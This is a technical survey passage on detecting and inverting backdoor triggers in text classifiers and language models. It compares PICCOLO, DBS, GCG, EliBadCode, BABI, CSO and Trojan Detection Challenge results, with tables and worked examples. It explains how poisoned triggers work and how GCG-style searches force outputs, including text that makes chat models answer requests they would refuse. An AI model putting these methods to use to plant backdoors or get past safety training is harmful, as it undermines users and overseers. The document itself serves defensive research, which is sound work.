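Liu and colleagues compared PICCOLO with their adaptation of GBDA and with T-Miner. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to rewrite nonsense sentences made of random words, so the defender needs no clean text. The training rewards the generator for keeping most of each sentence, changing its label, and making the same additions to many sentences. T-Miner then keeps the additions that flip the label of at least 60% of the nonsense sentences. Such additions also exist for clean models, so T-Miner flags a model only if at least one addition looks like an outlier in the classifier's last hidden layer.

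Azizi and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.75%. Their triggers had one to four words, and most of their models were recurrent networks, an older and simpler design than BERT.

The table shows the share of TrojAI test models that each method classified correctly. Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on only 100 randomly chosen models per row because it was slow. They did not run either of the other methods that PICCOLO is compared with on round 7, the named-entity round.

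| Round and model type | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5, DistilBERT | 0.885 | 0.694 | 0.57 |
| Round 5, BERT | 0.873 | 0.764 | 0.58 |
| Round 5, GPT | 0.858 | 0.761 | 0.56 |
| Round 6, DistilBERT | 0.917 | 0.646 | 0.53 |
| Round 6, GPT | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.51 |
| Round 7, DistilBERT | 0.917 | – | – |
| Round 7, BERT | 0.896 | – | – |
| Round 7, MobileBERT | 0.927 | – | – |
| Round 7, RoBERTa | 0.854 | – | – |

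T-Miner classified over 90% of the models as clean. It caught 36 of the 250 backdoored models it was tested on and wrongly flagged 11 of the 250 clean ones. On the "immensity" model, its generator added "minority" to one sentence, "concord" to another and "robbers" to a third, but none of these words had an attack success rate above 0.3. Liu and colleagues also ran T-Miner on 103 recurrent networks, the kind it was designed for, and it reached 0.883. Its poor TrojAI results are therefore probably due more to the larger models than to a faulty installation. However, their description of T-Miner omits the outlier test, and it isn't clear whether their runs included it.

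PICCOLO also came first in rounds 6 and 7 of NIST's blind tests, but another team did better in round 5. Some triggers in that round's hidden models also appeared in the training models. This favoured detectors trained on known examples, and Liu and colleagues added one to their own entry.

PICCOLO had the most trouble with long triggers. In round 5, it detected 96% of the backdoored models with a single-character trigger, 83% of those with a word, and 68% of those with a phrase or sentence, some longer than 30 words. In round 6, where the phrases were shorter strings of random words, it detected 84% of the models with phrase triggers.

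Liu and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated the round 6 test, which had 240 backdoored and 240 clean models.

| Version | Accuracy | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICCOLO | 0.907 | 213 | 18 |
| Tokens instead of words | 0.819 | 194 | 41 |
| No discriminativity analysis | 0.769 | 145 | 16 |
| Softmax instead of tanh and delayed normalisation | 0.776 | 174 | 42 |

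The discriminativity analysis contributed most, detecting 68 more backdoored models while adding two false alarms. Searching over words mainly prevented false alarms, because clean models often react to strings of fragments that don't form real words.

Later tests by other groups are less favourable. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran PICCOLO on newer language models that classify a text by generating the name of the category. On film reviews with two labels, it caught 54 of 80 backdoored models, but on questions with seven possible topics, it caught only one of 40. It raised no false alarms in either test, whereas DBS flagged most of the clean models in both. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but their results are a reason to doubt that PICCOLO's accuracy on the TrojAI classifiers carries over to models that generate category names.

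PICCOLO's results on Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, are also disputed. Liu and colleagues reported accuracies between 0.90 and 1.00 and attributed them to stock phrases that come with this structure. In one data set, for example, "when you" appeared in three clean training sentences and 120 poisoned ones. In the tests reported in *CLIBE*, PICCOLO often returned words other than these phrases, and the models did not depend notably on the words it returned. The choice of clean sentences could explain the difference, as *CLIBE* also suggests for DBS.

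### What the word list offers for repair

PICCOLO scans models for backdoors, and neither the paper nor its appendices include an experiment in removing one. The public code, PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*, contains the team's entries for the TrojAI detection rounds. Liu and colleagues note that most repair methods come from image recognition and that it is unclear how they would apply to text. In the TrojAI programme's final report by Reese and colleagues, the Purdue team gives a removal result for DBS but none for PICCOLO.

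PICCOLO's output could still be useful for fine-tuning because it includes the suspected target label and whole words that the defender can paste into training sentences. A string of token fragments is less convenient, since the tokeniser may split it differently once it is written out as text.

How much the words would help depends on which check flagged the model. In the round 6 test, 145 of the 213 detected models had a word or pair with an ASR above 0.9, so the defender could insert it and train the model to give the correct label. Only the discriminativity analysis caught the other 68, so for those the defender has a list of suspicious words but no combination known to set off the backdoor reliably.

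In the model with "belief" in its trigger, that word alone rarely flips the label, so the model already classifies most sentences containing it correctly. Fine-tuning on those sentences would produce little loss and probably change the weights very little, leaving the full trigger working. The defender could insert several of the listed words at once in the hope of finding a combination that flips the label, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

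## How does gradient-guided search work when every step must use real tokens?

DBS and PICCOLO search through blends of words and only later convert the result into real words. A gradient-guided token search uses real tokens throughout. It starts with a sequence of tokens, uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would lower the loss, and swaps one in. Because it never measures the loss of a blend, it can't settle on a point that has low loss but matches no token. But each swap jumps from one embedding to another, and the gradient doesn't reliably predict how the loss will change over a long jump.

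### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose the trigger has token $a$ at some position, and the defender wants to know how the loss would change if she replaced it with token $b$. She could make the swap and run the model, but testing every alternative in BERT's vocabulary would take 30,521 runs per position. The gradient approximates the change in loss for all of these tokens at once.

Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the two tokens, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, computed with $a$ in place. A small movement $\delta$ of the embedding changes the loss by about $\delta \cdot g$. Swapping $a$ for $b$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so

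$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

This is a *first-order* estimate, so it uses the slope of the loss at $e_a$ and ignores curvature between $e_a$ and $e_b$.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derives the same estimate using one-hot vectors. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is the derivative for $b$ minus the derivative for $a$. As shown earlier, each derivative is the dot product of the token's embedding with $g$, so this gives the same formula. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every token at every position.

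HotFlip was designed to fool classifiers by changing single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto switched a news classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. The attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label. A defender looking for a trigger wants to lower the loss on the suspected target label, so she picks the replacement with the most negative estimated change in loss instead of the most positive.

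Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews, but allowed only swaps that were likely to preserve the meaning. Under those rules they fooled the classifier on just 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger doesn't have to preserve meaning, so the defender can consider the whole vocabulary.

### An example where the estimate is wrong

The earlier invented vocabulary had "good" at (2, 0), "film" at (0, 1) and "dull" at (−2, 1). Add a planted trigger, "cobalt", at (1, 0), and suppose that the loss towards the suspected label at a point $(x, y)$ is

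$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) \;=\; 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + y^2\right]$$

The loss is lowest at "cobalt", where it is 0.05. The search starts at "film", where the loss is 1.05 and the gradient, $(x-1,\,y)$, is (−1, 1). For "good", the estimated change in loss is (2, −1) · (−1, 1) = −3.

| Replacement for "film" | Movement | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (2, −1) | −3 | −0.5 |
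| "cobalt" | (1, −1) | −2 | −1.0 |
| "dull" | (−2, 0) | +2 | +4.0 |

The estimate correctly rules out "dull", but it ranks "good" above the planted trigger. It is calculated as if the loss kept falling at the same rate all the way to "good", but the loss starts to rise again a little over halfway there. With this loss function, the estimate is too low by half the squared distance between the two embeddings, so the error grows quickly with that distance. A token at (4, −1) would rank even higher than "good", with an estimated change of −6, although it would actually raise the loss by 4.

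A defender who relies on the top estimate alone will choose "good". If she runs the model on the two best candidates instead, she will find "cobalt".

### Universal triggers

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the estimate to look for one sequence that changes the model's answer on many different inputs. This method, called UAT in the DBS comparison, averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, so it solves the same problem as trigger inversion.

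The search for a sentiment trigger starts from "the the the" and works from left to right. At each position, it ranks the vocabulary by estimated loss, runs the model with each of the top 20 tokens, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates worked much better than accepting the top one. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then switching to the nearest real token, but this moved toward a good trigger more slowly.

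Wallace and colleagues' models had no backdoors, yet the search still found strong triggers. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. The search had even excluded words that express sentiment. The classifiers were recurrent networks, and models like BERT may be harder to fool. Still, a search restricted to real tokens can raise false alarms too, especially if it can use as many as ten.

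### The GCG loop

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They used it to find text that makes chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. A defender can use the same algorithm for trigger inversion by measuring the loss on the suspected target instead. Each step works as follows:

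1. Compute the gradient at every position of the current sequence.
2. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Make a batch of $B$ new sequences. Each one differs from the current sequence by a single swap, with a random position and a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch to get the exact losses.
5. Keep the sequence with the lowest loss and start again.

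Zou and colleagues used a sequence of 20 tokens, with $k = 256$ and $B = 512$. The shortlists then contain 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. Testing these swaps exactly takes most of the computation.

GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and uses all of a step's evaluations there. GCG spreads the same number of evaluations across all positions, which Zou and colleagues found worked much better. UAT also works on one position at a time, so it can use a step on a token that is already right, while GCG can make whichever tested swap helps most, at any position.

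The gradient in GCG only has to put some useful swaps on the shortlist, because GCG then chooses between them by their exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

Even with exact evaluation, the loss can go up, because GCG keeps the best sequence in the batch without checking that it beats the current one. GCG also changes only one token at a time. If a trigger had three tokens and the model reacted only to all three together, no single swap would bring the search closer to it. Shen and colleagues found that part of a long trigger often works by itself, which suggests that such triggers are unusual, but an attacker could try to create one.

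### Why UAT's loss fluctuates

Shen and colleagues plotted the loss during a UAT search on a backdoored question-answering model. The loss jumped up and down and ended well above the loss that DBS reached. They attribute this to the rugged loss surface between real tokens, where the slope at one token may not point toward a better one.

This can happen in the invented example if the defender always accepts the top estimate. She moves from "film" to "good", and the loss falls from 1.05 to 0.55. At "good" the gradient is (1, 0), so the estimated changes in loss are −1 for "cobalt", −2 for "film" and −4 for "dull". She moves to "dull", and the loss jumps to 5.05. From there, the estimates are −13 for "good" and −10 for "cobalt", so she returns to "good". The search then alternates between these two tokens and never tries the planted trigger.

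The loss in this example is smooth and bowl-shaped, which shows that long jumps can make a search fluctuate even when the loss surface isn't rugged. UAT is most prone to this with one candidate per position, the setting in Shen and colleagues' comparison. Their explanation is plausible, but UAT probably behaves better with the 20 candidates that Wallace and colleagues used than the plot suggests.

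A relaxation avoids long jumps because its optimiser moves the embedding a little at a time, and the gradient is reliable over such short distances. DBS then has to use a changing temperature to get from blends of tokens to real ones. GCG does make long jumps, so it tests many swaps before making one.

### How EliBadCode adapts GCG to find backdoors

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns GCG into a defence called EliBadCode. It works on models that analyse computer programs, for example by classifying code as defective or sound. In one of the attacks studied, renaming a function to "testo_init" makes the backdoored model classify defective code as sound.

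EliBadCode narrows the vocabulary, chooses where to put the trigger, runs GCG, and removes useless tokens from the result. Sun and colleagues left out three of these stages, one at a time, to see how much each contributes. The table shows the results for one backdoored defect detector built on CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code. The ASR is the planted trigger's success rate after the defender has fine-tuned the model against the inverted trigger.

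| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.07% | 100% |
| No vocabulary filter | 63.73% | 100% |
| No choice of position | 62.57% | 0.24% |
| No removal of useless tokens | 60.98% | 0.08% |
| Full EliBadCode | 62.57% | 0.24% |

The attacks in the study hide their triggers in identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. Every programming language restricts these names, and code that breaks the rules won't compile, so triggers must follow them too. In Java, a name must start with a letter, a dollar sign or an underscore, and may continue only with those characters and digits. EliBadCode discards every token that doesn't fit these rules, which reduces CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838. For a five-token trigger, this makes the number of possible sequences about 320 times smaller.

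Without the filter, the search found nothing close to the planted trigger, and the ASR was still 100% after fine-tuning. The filter was therefore essential on this model with the other settings unchanged, though a longer run or a larger shortlist might have made up for its absence. Ordinary language has no equally strict rule about which words may form a trigger, so an attacker can choose a trigger outside PICCOLO's word list far more easily than one that this filter excludes.

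Sun and colleagues also tried the filter with DBS, but the results were unsatisfactory. They think a smaller vocabulary gives the relaxation more local optima, though they report no test of this.

GCG can find identifier names that change the model's answer but have nothing to do with the backdoor. Sun and colleagues noticed that such names work only in certain positions. They used GCG to find one, "evalCodeoOpenraught", at the first identifier of a program. It also worked at a few other identifiers, including the third and eighth, but not at the rest, whereas the planted trigger "testo_init" worked at all of them.

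EliBadCode therefore looks for a place where an accidental trigger is unlikely to work. It replaces each identifier in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token and records how much the loss on the correct label changes. It inserts the trigger where the change is smallest, since the model depends least on the name there. EliBadCode repeats this for every clean program, so the position differs between programs.

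The search then reached a trigger close to the planted one in 25 epochs, compared with 52 when Sun and colleagues left this stage out. At some of the more sensitive positions, it found no effective trigger even after 100 epochs. But the final accuracy and ASR in the table are the same with and without this stage, so the stage saved time on this model but didn't improve the repair.

**Running GCG.** EliBadCode starts from five random tokens and runs the GCG loop for 100 iterations, with a shortlist of 64 tokens per position and 64 test sequences per step. It does this for every possible target label. (Code search has no fixed labels, so there the search also has to find the word in a user's query that activates the backdoor.)

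A shortlist that's too small may leave out the right token, but if it's too large, the random batch will probably miss that token. With five positions and 64 tokens for each, there are 320 possible swaps, and any particular one has about an 18% chance of appearing in a batch of 64. With 256 tokens per position, the chance falls to about 5%. A larger batch improves the odds but takes longer to test.

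The search also couldn't find the correct trigger with fewer than 20 clean examples. Results were best with 30, the most that Sun and colleagues' server could handle. Fifty iterations were too few for some models, but 100 were enough in all 27 combinations of attack, task and model they tried.

EliBadCode decides which label is the target by running an outlier test on the losses and triggers. Defect detection has only two labels, too few for the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how their test avoids this problem. They report that EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models while DBS had a false positive rate of 50%, but six models are too few to show that the test is reliable.

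As in DBS, the inverted trigger has a fixed length, so some of its five tokens may contribute nothing. The last stage, which Sun and colleagues call *trigger anchoring*, filters out these tokens. It removes each token in turn, measures the loss on the target label again, and keeps the token only if removing it changes the loss by more than 0.15. Sun and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing useful and useless tokens in models whose triggers they knew.

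Anchoring mainly protects ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning the model on a trigger that contains useless tokens can change how it treats clean programs containing those tokens. Without anchoring, the ASR fell slightly further, to 0.08%, but accuracy dropped from 62.57% to 60.98%. Accuracy was 54.92% on test programs that contained the useless tokens.

Anchoring also brings the inverted trigger closer to the planted one. Sun and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For defect detection, the distance from the planted trigger, "testo_init", was 16 without anchoring and 6 with it. The trigger DBS found had a distance of 19. Since "testo_init" has only ten characters, a distance of 6 is still far from an exact match.

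The test can also give wrong results. If two tokens each set off the backdoor alone, removing either one hardly changes the loss, so anchoring would discard both. Because the test uses only the size of the change, anchoring would also keep a token whose removal makes the trigger much stronger. Sun and colleagues don't report how often either error happens, but a defender could catch both by measuring the shortened trigger's loss before using it for fine-tuning.

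## How often is the planted trigger itself recovered?

A search can succeed by correctly flagging a model as backdoored, finding a string that forces the target output, or finding the string that the attacker planted. One kind of success doesn't guarantee another. PICCOLO flagged one model because of the word "belief", which was part of the trigger but rarely flipped the label on its own. The GCG search in EliBadCode found "evalCodeoOpenraught", which changed a model's answer but had nothing to do with the backdoor.

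There is less evidence on recovering the planted trigger than on detecting backdoored models. The main results for DBS, for example, measure only whether it correctly classifies models as clean or backdoored. In classifiers, PICCOLO often finds one word of a trigger but seldom the whole phrase. In language models, a large competition in 2023 produced no clear evidence of trigger recovery, and researchers have tested later, more successful methods on only a few triggers.

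### Finding one planted word in a classifier

Liu and colleagues checked where PICCOLO ranked the planted words in the 24 backdoored models of TrojAI's round 6 training set. Half of the models were built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and half on GPT-2. For triggers with several words, they counted only the highest-ranked word. The table shows the number of models in each range of ranks.

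| Best rank of a planted word | PICCOLO, DistilBERT | GBDA, DistilBERT | PICCOLO, GPT | GBDA, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 to 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 to 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 100 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

PICCOLO ranked a planted word in the top 10 for 10 of the 12 DistilBERT models and in the top 20 for 10 of the 12 GPT models. GBDA ranked one in the top 20 for three of the 12 models in each group, and T-Miner did so for none.

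PICCOLO had a slightly easier task than GBDA because it ranked about 7,000 words, while GBDA must have ranked a longer list, since one of its ranks was 8,022. But luck explains very little of PICCOLO's result. A random ranking would have about a 1% chance of placing any word from a seven-word trigger in the top 10.

In 19 of these models the trigger was a phrase of three to seven words, so finding one word still leaves most of the trigger unknown.

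In *ParaFuzz*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later ran PICCOLO on the same 24 models and found much less overlap. ParaFuzz looks for poisoned inputs rather than poisoned models. It has ChatGPT paraphrase each input and treats the input as poisoned if the classifier's answer changes. To choose a paraphrasing instruction, Yan and colleagues needed examples of poisoned text, so they inserted PICCOLO's strings into clean sentences and kept the sentences that the model then misclassified.

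They report that these strings usually differ completely from the planted triggers. Only about three of the 24 contain a planted word or character ("fortress", "commentator" and the letter "e"). A few others seem related in meaning to their triggers. The string for "tale", for example, includes "arabian" and "nursery".

The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. ParaFuzz and PICCOLO share three authors, so inexperience with the tool is unlikely to explain the difference. But many of the strings in ParaFuzz contain word fragments and oddities like "inventoryQuantity", which a list of common English words could not produce. Yan and colleagues probably used a version that searches over tokens, which Liu and colleagues had already found weaker. The results also vary between runs or versions. On the model where Liu and colleagues' search ranked the trigger word "belief" first, the ParaFuzz run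 returned another trigger word, "commentator", twice but never returned "belief".

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, measured recovery directly. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with 10 triggers for each of 100 target strings. A trigger was a piece of text that should make the model continue with its target string.

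Teams received all 100 target strings and the 200 triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. A real defender would rarely know the exact harmful output and would not have 200 of the attacker's triggers to study.

The organisers scored each team in two ways, both using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from machine translation. BLEU calculates the shares of a guess's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Guesses shorter than the reference lose points.

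*Recall* measures how closely the inverted triggers match the planted ones. (In the earlier tests of DBS, recall meant the share of backdoored models that the method flagged.) For one target string, let $P$ be the set of planted triggers and $Q$ the team's guesses:

$$R \;=\; \frac{\sum_{p\in P} b(p)}{|P|}, \qquad b(p) \;=\; \max_{q\in Q}\,\text{BLEU}(q,p)$$

Here $b(p)$ is the score of the guess that most resembles the planted trigger $p$, and the final recall is the average of $R$ over all the targets. *REASR*, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, ignores the planted triggers and measures whether the guesses work:

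$$\text{REASR} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of guesses, $T_i$ is the target string and $G_i$ is what the model writes after the guessed trigger. Despite its name, REASR gives partial credit when the model reproduces only part of the target.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the smaller of the competition's two models, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

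| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

PEZ adjusts a continuous vector for each position but computes its gradient at the nearest real token. ARCA is a gradient-guided token search like GCG.

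The winning team's strings forced the target output almost perfectly, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The other methods had lower recall than random sentences, perhaps because the random sentences imitated the style of the known triggers, while gradient search tends to produce gibberish.

Forcing strings were not hard to find. Most teams reached a REASR close to 100%, and even simple evolutionary searches that use no gradients succeeded. The low scores in the upper rows probably reflect how those methods were set up.

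### Why random sentences score above zero

Unrelated sentences often share a few words. Suppose the planted trigger is "please list the three oldest rivers in Europe" and the guess is "please list the main reasons for the war". The guess matches the trigger on three of its eight words, two of its seven pairs of adjacent words, one of its six three-word sequences, and none of its five four-word sequences.

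Applied strictly, the BLEU formula gives 0 here, because one of the four shares is zero. Scoring software often avoids this by counting the first missing match as half a match, which makes the last share 0.1. The score is then

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.21$$

The guess scores 0.21 but gives the defender no information about rivers. The competition's software presumably made a similar adjustment, since Maloyan and colleagues attribute the random baseline to accidental matches. Recall also counts only the best guess for each planted trigger, so submitting many different guesses raises the score. One team submitted 20 guesses per target and dropped those that were too similar to each other.

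Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the random baseline at about 0.14. Even if the winning team's entire lead over that baseline came from exact matches, they would account for only about 3% of the 800 hidden triggers. If the baseline were at the upper end of the range, the team would have no lead over it.

### What the gap between the two scores means

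An *accidental trigger* is a string that forces the target output without having been planted. Maloyan attributes the gap between recall and REASR to the enormous number of possible token sequences. This is part of the reason, since more sequences mean more accidental triggers, but a faster or longer search would not necessarily close the gap.

Maloyan and colleagues report a more basic obstacle. When they started a search from a planted trigger, which has a low loss, the optimiser easily found nearby strings with an even lower loss. A search that happened to reach a planted trigger would therefore move on. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase. Improvements there took more steps to find, but the planted triggers still weren't consistently better than nearby strings. Maloyan and colleagues also tried optimising several other quantities, but none singled out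 the planted triggers.

REASR alone can't show that an attacker planted anything. GCG was designed to force chosen outputs from models without backdoors, and Maloyan and colleagues suggest that accidental triggers may reflect weaknesses that no one planted.

One sign that the planted backdoors had left a trace was that a team's search for a trigger went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for a different target, even if the two had nothing in common. The team therefore started its searches from known triggers and from strings that had already worked. This helps a defender find more forcing strings, but only once she has a real trigger.

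The competition was an unusual test because real attackers have little reason to put 1,000 backdoors in one model, and that many could interfere with each other. Its results don't show that a single short trigger is equally hard to recover.

### Penalising words that belong to the target class

Some accidental triggers are words that naturally suggest the target label, such as "magnificent" for a positive review. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, designed a search, BABI, to rank such words lower. They complain that earlier studies of trigger inversion, including those of DBS and PICCOLO, never showed that their methods find planted triggers. The complaint is fair for whole phrases, though PICCOLO's word ranks and its recovery of "immensity" are partial exceptions.

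BABI first gives each token to the language model as it was before fine-tuning on the task, and discards the token if that model strongly associates it with a label. With the thresholds Li and colleagues chose, this removed 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative".

Some class-related words get past this filter, so BABI also applies what Li and colleagues call *implicit blacklisting*. It scores a candidate trigger $z$ for target label $t$ as

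$$L_t(z) \;=\; M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t$ measures how strongly the candidate pushes sentences from other classes towards the target label. It is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over the clean sentences, so a lower value means a stronger push. $K_t$ measures how similar the model's internal activations on the candidate alone are to those on ordinary sentences from the target class. A word like "magnificent" should be very similar to positive reviews, which worsens its score, while a planted word should push hard towards the label without this similarity.

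Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40. Suppose "magnificent" has $M_t = -0.9$ and $K_t = 0.30$, while "seriously" has $M_t = -0.6$ and $K_t = 0.25$. "Magnificent" has the stronger effect, but "seriously" ranks higher because its score is lower, at 9.4 compared with 11.1. At this setting, a difference of 0.05 in similarity counts as much as the whole possible range of $M_t$. The penalty therefore strongly affects the ranking, though Li and colleagues report that the planted words stayed in the top 20 over a wide range of $\lambda$.

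The search is greedy. It scores every remaining token and keeps the best 20, then extends those with each of the other tokens in every order and again keeps the best 20, stopping at three tokens.

Li and colleagues tested BABI on ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5 small, each fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned five copies with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and left the other five clean. In three of the poisoned copies, they added the phrase to between 0.5% and 1% of negative reviews and changed the label. In the other two, they added it to 5% or 7% of positive reviews and kept the correct label.

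The word "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in all five poisoned models. Li and colleagues show results for pairs in three models, where "Tell seriously" ranked first, fifth and eighth. They show results for triples in two models. "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other, behind the accidental trigger "Overall some treat".

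Recovery was much better here than in the 2023 competition, but the task was much easier, with one three-token trigger, two possible labels and a small model. The output is a ranked list, so a defender who didn't already know the trigger could not tell which of the top candidates it was. The greedy search also works only if at least one word of the trigger has a noticeable effect on its own, as "seriously" did.

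Li and colleagues object to methods that need a clean model, yet their own filter relies on the original FLAN-T5, which they assume is clean. This is a weaker assumption than having a clean model already trained for the task, but it fails if the attacker poisoned the original model.

In the 2026 follow-up *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues tested a newer search, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), on several sizes of Qwen3 and FLAN-T5. Competing methods such as UAT recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but not others. PICCOLO couldn't be tested on "mb" because its word list didn't include it. CSO's advantage was greatest for the trigger "Tell me seriously."

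*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) extends CSO to backdoors that make a model write longer answers. The experiments used two summarisation data sets and four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. For "Tell me seriously" and "seriously", the table gives the lowest and highest counts across these eight combinations. "Briefly" has results for only one data set.

| Planted trigger | Tokens | CSO | Baseline ("ML") |
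|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Briefly" | 2 | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 3 | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |

These are the strongest recovery results for language models so far, but it is unclear what the counts measure. The totals are 10, 20 and 30 for triggers of one, two and three tokens, which suggests that they count tokens recovered over ten runs. However, the text describes the figures for "Briefly" as shares of runs. If the counts are of tokens, 24 of 30 could mean that the search found the complete phrase in as few as four of the ten runs. Either way, CSO clearly outperforms the baseline on the longer triggers.

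### Testing candidates by changing them slightly

Another approach is to collect many candidate triggers and test how small changes affect each one. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) tried this on TrojAI models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The planted triggers were phrases or sentences of four to eight words. For example, "It is produced in the liver" made a model respond with "Robert Griffin III 2012 present".

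Their method doesn't search for an input that produces a known output. It relies on the model having memorised the poisoned text so well that it will recite the trigger and the response after seeing just the first word or two. The method has three stages:

1. *Filtration.* Compare the probabilities that the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 give to each possible first token. Keep the 600 tokens whose probability has risen most.
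2. *Identification.* Let the suspect model continue from each of these tokens, paired with a few common opening tokens. Keep the text as a candidate if it contains a long enough run of tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least 0.9.
3. *Verification.* Change each candidate and check what happens to the response.

The model recited "The books have been translated into 64 languages" when it started from "The books", but not when it started from "The" or "books" alone.

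Identification produces many false candidates because language models also memorise ordinary text. To verify a candidate, the method first appends a harmless instruction to it, such as "Reply in English". If the response changes greatly, the method treats the candidate as a possible trigger. It then changes the candidate's capitalisation or inserts punctuation, and measures how often the same response returns. It uses the highest share among the model's candidates as the probability that the model has a backdoor.

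The first check cut the candidates from 69 to 11 in one poisoned model and from 93 to 7 in another, but only from 112 to 67 in a third. The method recovered all the planted triggers in the two training models, and these triggers had the highest shares of repeated responses. It also perfectly separated the six poisoned test models from the six clean ones, but Bhasin and colleagues do not report how many planted triggers it recovered there.

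They also tried beam search instead of the simple continuation. It found all the planted triggers without any opening tokens, but verification removed far fewer candidates, and one clean model had a high score. The scores still separated poisoned models from clean ones well, with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

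Bhasin and colleagues then tested whether verification could tell planted triggers from accidental ones when both worked. They used five Llama 2 models from a competition on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, along with strings that contestants had found. Changing a string usually altered its effect, but planted triggers were less sensitive. In every model, appending an instruction changed the harmfulness score less for the planted trigger (by 5% to 73%) than for the contestants' strings (by an average of 28% to 141%). The AUC for telling the two kinds apart was 0.90 with appended instructions and 0.84 with small character changes.

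A plausible reason is that the contestants had optimised their strings for the strongest effect, so almost any change would weaken them. The attacker's trigger gets its effect from training on many different prompts. Sun and colleagues saw a similar difference in code models, where the planted name worked at every identifier and the accidental one worked only at some.

The same change nevertheless has opposite interpretations in the two experiments. In the TrojAI models, a candidate passes the first check if appending an instruction changes the response a great deal. In the competition models, the planted trigger is the candidate whose effect changes least. Bhasin and colleagues also contradict themselves in their general description, writing in one place that true triggers survive these larger changes and in another that they don't. A defender with an unfamiliar model would have to know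 which kind of backdoor it had before interpreting the result. Small character changes are a safer test, because planted triggers tended to survive them in both experiments.

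## What does it cost to search a whole vocabulary?

Trying every possible trigger, without using gradients, is practical only for very short triggers. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. At 10,000 sequences a second, testing every token takes three seconds and testing every pair takes 26 hours. Testing all of the sequences of three tokens, about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$, would take 90 years. DBS searches a classifier of BERT's size in three to ten minutes because each gradient gives it information about every token at once.

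With a model that processes 10,000 sentences a second, the search would take 90 years if the defender tested each sequence on one clean sentence, and 1,800 years if she used 20. She could avoid most of the extra time by trying each sequence on one sentence first and dropping those that fail.

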